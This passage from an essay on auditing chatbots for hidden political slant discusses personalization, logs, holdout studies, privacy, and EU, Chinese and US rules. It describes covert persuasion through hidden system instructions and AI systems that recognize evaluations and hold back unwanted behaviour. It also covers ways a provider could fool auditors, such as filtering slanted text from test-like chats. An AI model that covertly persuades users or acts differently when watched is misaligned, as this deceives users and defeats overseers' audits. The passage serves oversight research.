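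The auditor also has to test the product people use. Many researchers send questions through a programming interface because it is faster, but OpenAI points out that its product includes layers beyond the model, such as memory and custom instructions. An auditor who tests only through the programming interface could therefore miss a slant in the consumer app's system message.

Participants' ratings give some support to Velez and colleagues' argument that covert persuasion must show up in a chatbot's replies. People rated the overt conversation 1.28 SD more biased than a neutral one, compared with 0.12 SD for the covert chatbot. The overt conversation was also about ten times as persuasive, so perceived bias rose roughly in proportion to persuasion, although the two ratings used different comparison groups. A provider that wants a larger effect will therefore probably leave more evidence.

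But that evidence appears only in the replies that particular users receive. Badouard (2026) explains in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* that a chatbot's answers can depend on past conversations and on personal information users have shared. He imagines French voters asking a chatbot, on the day of the first round of the 2027 presidential election, to tell them whom to vote for based on months of conversation. An auditor with a new account has no such history and will get a different answer.

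A rare or targeted slant also takes many test conversations to find. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor whose test conversations resembled real ones would need 87 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. If the provider used the instruction on only 1% of users, and the auditor didn't know which, the auditor would need about 8,800. Even then, one mention wouldn't prove a slant, because ordinary chatbots sometimes bring up basic income too.

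A provider could also treat auditors differently from ordinary users. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) cites AI systems that learned to recognize an evaluation and held back unwanted behaviour until it was over. A provider wouldn't need such a model, since it could screen the replies instead. Velez and colleagues used a second model to judge whether each mention of basic income fitted the conversation, and before participants saw the replies, their platform deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. The same kind of filter could remove slanted passages from conversations that look like tests.

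The best way to account for personalization is to audit real users' accounts. Volunteers could install a browser extension that asks the chatbot the same questions from their accounts each month, and the auditor could compare the answers given to supporters and opponents of a basic income. Detecting a 0.1 SD difference in slant would take about 1,600 accounts on each side. The provider would find it harder to single out these accounts because they have years of ordinary use behind them, though it might still recognize the repeated questions. Volunteers may also differ from other users, and the audit would miss anything the chatbot says about a basic income in conversations on other subjects.

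### Logs and holdout studies

An auditor with access to aggregate logs, as in Anthropic's 2026 pilot for outside researchers, can measure how often a topic comes up and how many accounts it reaches. Test questions can't measure either. A provider could still mislead the auditor by choosing which accounts to include or by leaving out a product in which the slant is worse. To check for omissions, the auditor can hold a few thousand conversations on an unusual subject from ordinary accounts and then ask for the total count on that subject. If the planted conversations are missing, the log is incomplete. This check doesn't test whether the provider has sorted the conversations honestly.

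Logs should also include a dated record of every change to the system prompt, and the provider should not be able to edit that record afterwards. If a chatbot's answers began to tilt on a Tuesday, an auditor could then see what changed in the prompt that day and who approved it.

An independent holdout study measures belief itself, which is what the budget limits. Velez and colleagues did this without any provider's cooperation by building their own chatbot on commercially available models. Their approach can show what effect a hidden instruction would have, but not what effect ChatGPT or Gemini is having now, because those products have their own instructions and users. Measuring that requires the provider to randomly assign people to versions and let outsiders run the survey.

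The provider would then know who was in which group, so it could quietly give a milder version to the people it expected the auditor to survey. To prevent this, the provider could give the auditor the full list of assignments in advance, and the auditor could recruit respondents without revealing their names. An auditor should also ask for two groups that receive the same version. A large difference between their results would show a problem with the assignment or the survey. Velez and colleagues had such a pair, and the groups' average opinions differed by only 0.009 SD before the overt conversation, well within the range of chance.

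Weekly questions can detect a possible problem in days and a holdout can confirm it in months, so an enforceable rule would probably need both. Badouard reports that French and European authorities are bringing in computing and data-mining expertise to develop new audit methods for chatbots.

### What the law limits

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing manipulation directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if those techniques materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

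A slanted assistant could easily fall outside this ban. A shift of 0.034 SD in opinions about a basic income changes few decisions, and it would be hard to name anyone it significantly harmed. Franklin and colleagues criticized a June 2023 draft for covering behaviour but not preferences. An AI system could change what people want and affect their behaviour only much later, when nobody would connect the two. The final text kept the focus on behaviour.

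The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act's rules for such models. Signatories to its safety chapter must assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", which includes the strategic distortion of beliefs across large populations, but they set their own acceptable level of risk. The code doesn't specify an influence budget, but if a company wrote one into its safety framework, the code would require the company to follow it.

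The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, sets a user threshold for extra duties but no cap on influence. The European Commission can designate platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Designated services must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, pay for an independent audit every year, and give approved researchers access to data.

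The duties apply only once the Commission designates a service, so a chatbot can be far above the threshold without having them. Google Search, including the AI summaries it displays, has been on the list of designated services since 2023, as has X, the social network that hosts Grok. In October 2025, OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it. The list changes, so an auditor who wants data under this law should first check whether it includes the chatbot in question.

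China regulates influence on opinion more openly. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilize society to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard adds numerical tests. A provider samples the model's answers to a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable answers include those that incite the overthrow of the socialist system. This test measures the model's text rather than its effect on people's beliefs.

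The US order against "woke AI", signed in July 2025, covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, not what the same companies offer the public. It requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and lets sellers comply partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A seller whose model breaks these rules can lose government contracts.

These four regimes regulate techniques, risk assessments, forbidden content and government purchases. None of them limits the total change in a population's beliefs, so an influence budget would be a new kind of rule.

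### Objections to any limit

Free speech protections are a serious obstacle to a legal cap, at least in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. A cap on slant measured against a balanced model looks much like that kind of interference. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answers count as the company's speech, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them that way at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. Even if they don't count, users have an interest in hearing what an assistant would otherwise tell them.

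Defenders of a cap can reply that users could still ask for any argument and companies could still state their views openly. This reply helps with requested content but doesn't resolve the Court's concern, because someone still has to define balance. The objection is much weaker against a limit that a company adopts voluntarily or a law that requires only measurement and disclosure.

State control of opinion is a harder problem. A government with the power to cap an assistant's influence could use that power to protect its own popularity, by setting the baseline at current opinion and treating any movement away from it as a breach. This risk exists in democracies too. The American order requires neutrality but singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology, which the order's opponents would not consider neutral.

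The usual proposal for preventing a government from abusing the limit is to divide the powers. A legislature sets the size of the limit, and an independent body chooses the baseline and the questions before anyone sees results. The limit should also apply equally to shifts in either direction. These safeguards depend on courts and regulators that a determined government can weaken, so they work best in countries where abuse is least likely. Having no limit, however, leaves control over opinion with whoever can edit the system prompt. A rule covering only questions on the ballot in the weeks before a vote would give both governments and companies fewer opportunities for abuse.

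Checking a limit on an AI system's influence over beliefs also raises a surveillance problem, because it means collecting people's political opinions, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Linking those opinions to chat logs would create a record of what people think and what changed their minds, which would be very useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate them.

Most of this danger is avoidable, because a holdout study only needs to record which version each volunteer had and how they answered the survey, not their conversations. The auditor can also add random noise to the results before publishing them. With 20,000 people in each group, a five-point scale and a privacy loss of *ε* = 0.1, the noise would add a typical error of about 0.003 SD to the comparison between groups, while sampling alone contributes about 0.01 SD.

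Protecting volunteers' privacy reduces an audit's accuracy more when the group is small. For 200 people in one contested district, the same privacy protection adds an error of about 0.2 SD to their average, enough to hide almost any slant. Audits of personalized answers are even more intrusive because they need real accounts with real histories. A regulator would have to choose between weaker privacy for the volunteers and weaker protection from influence for the small groups that a provider could most easily target.
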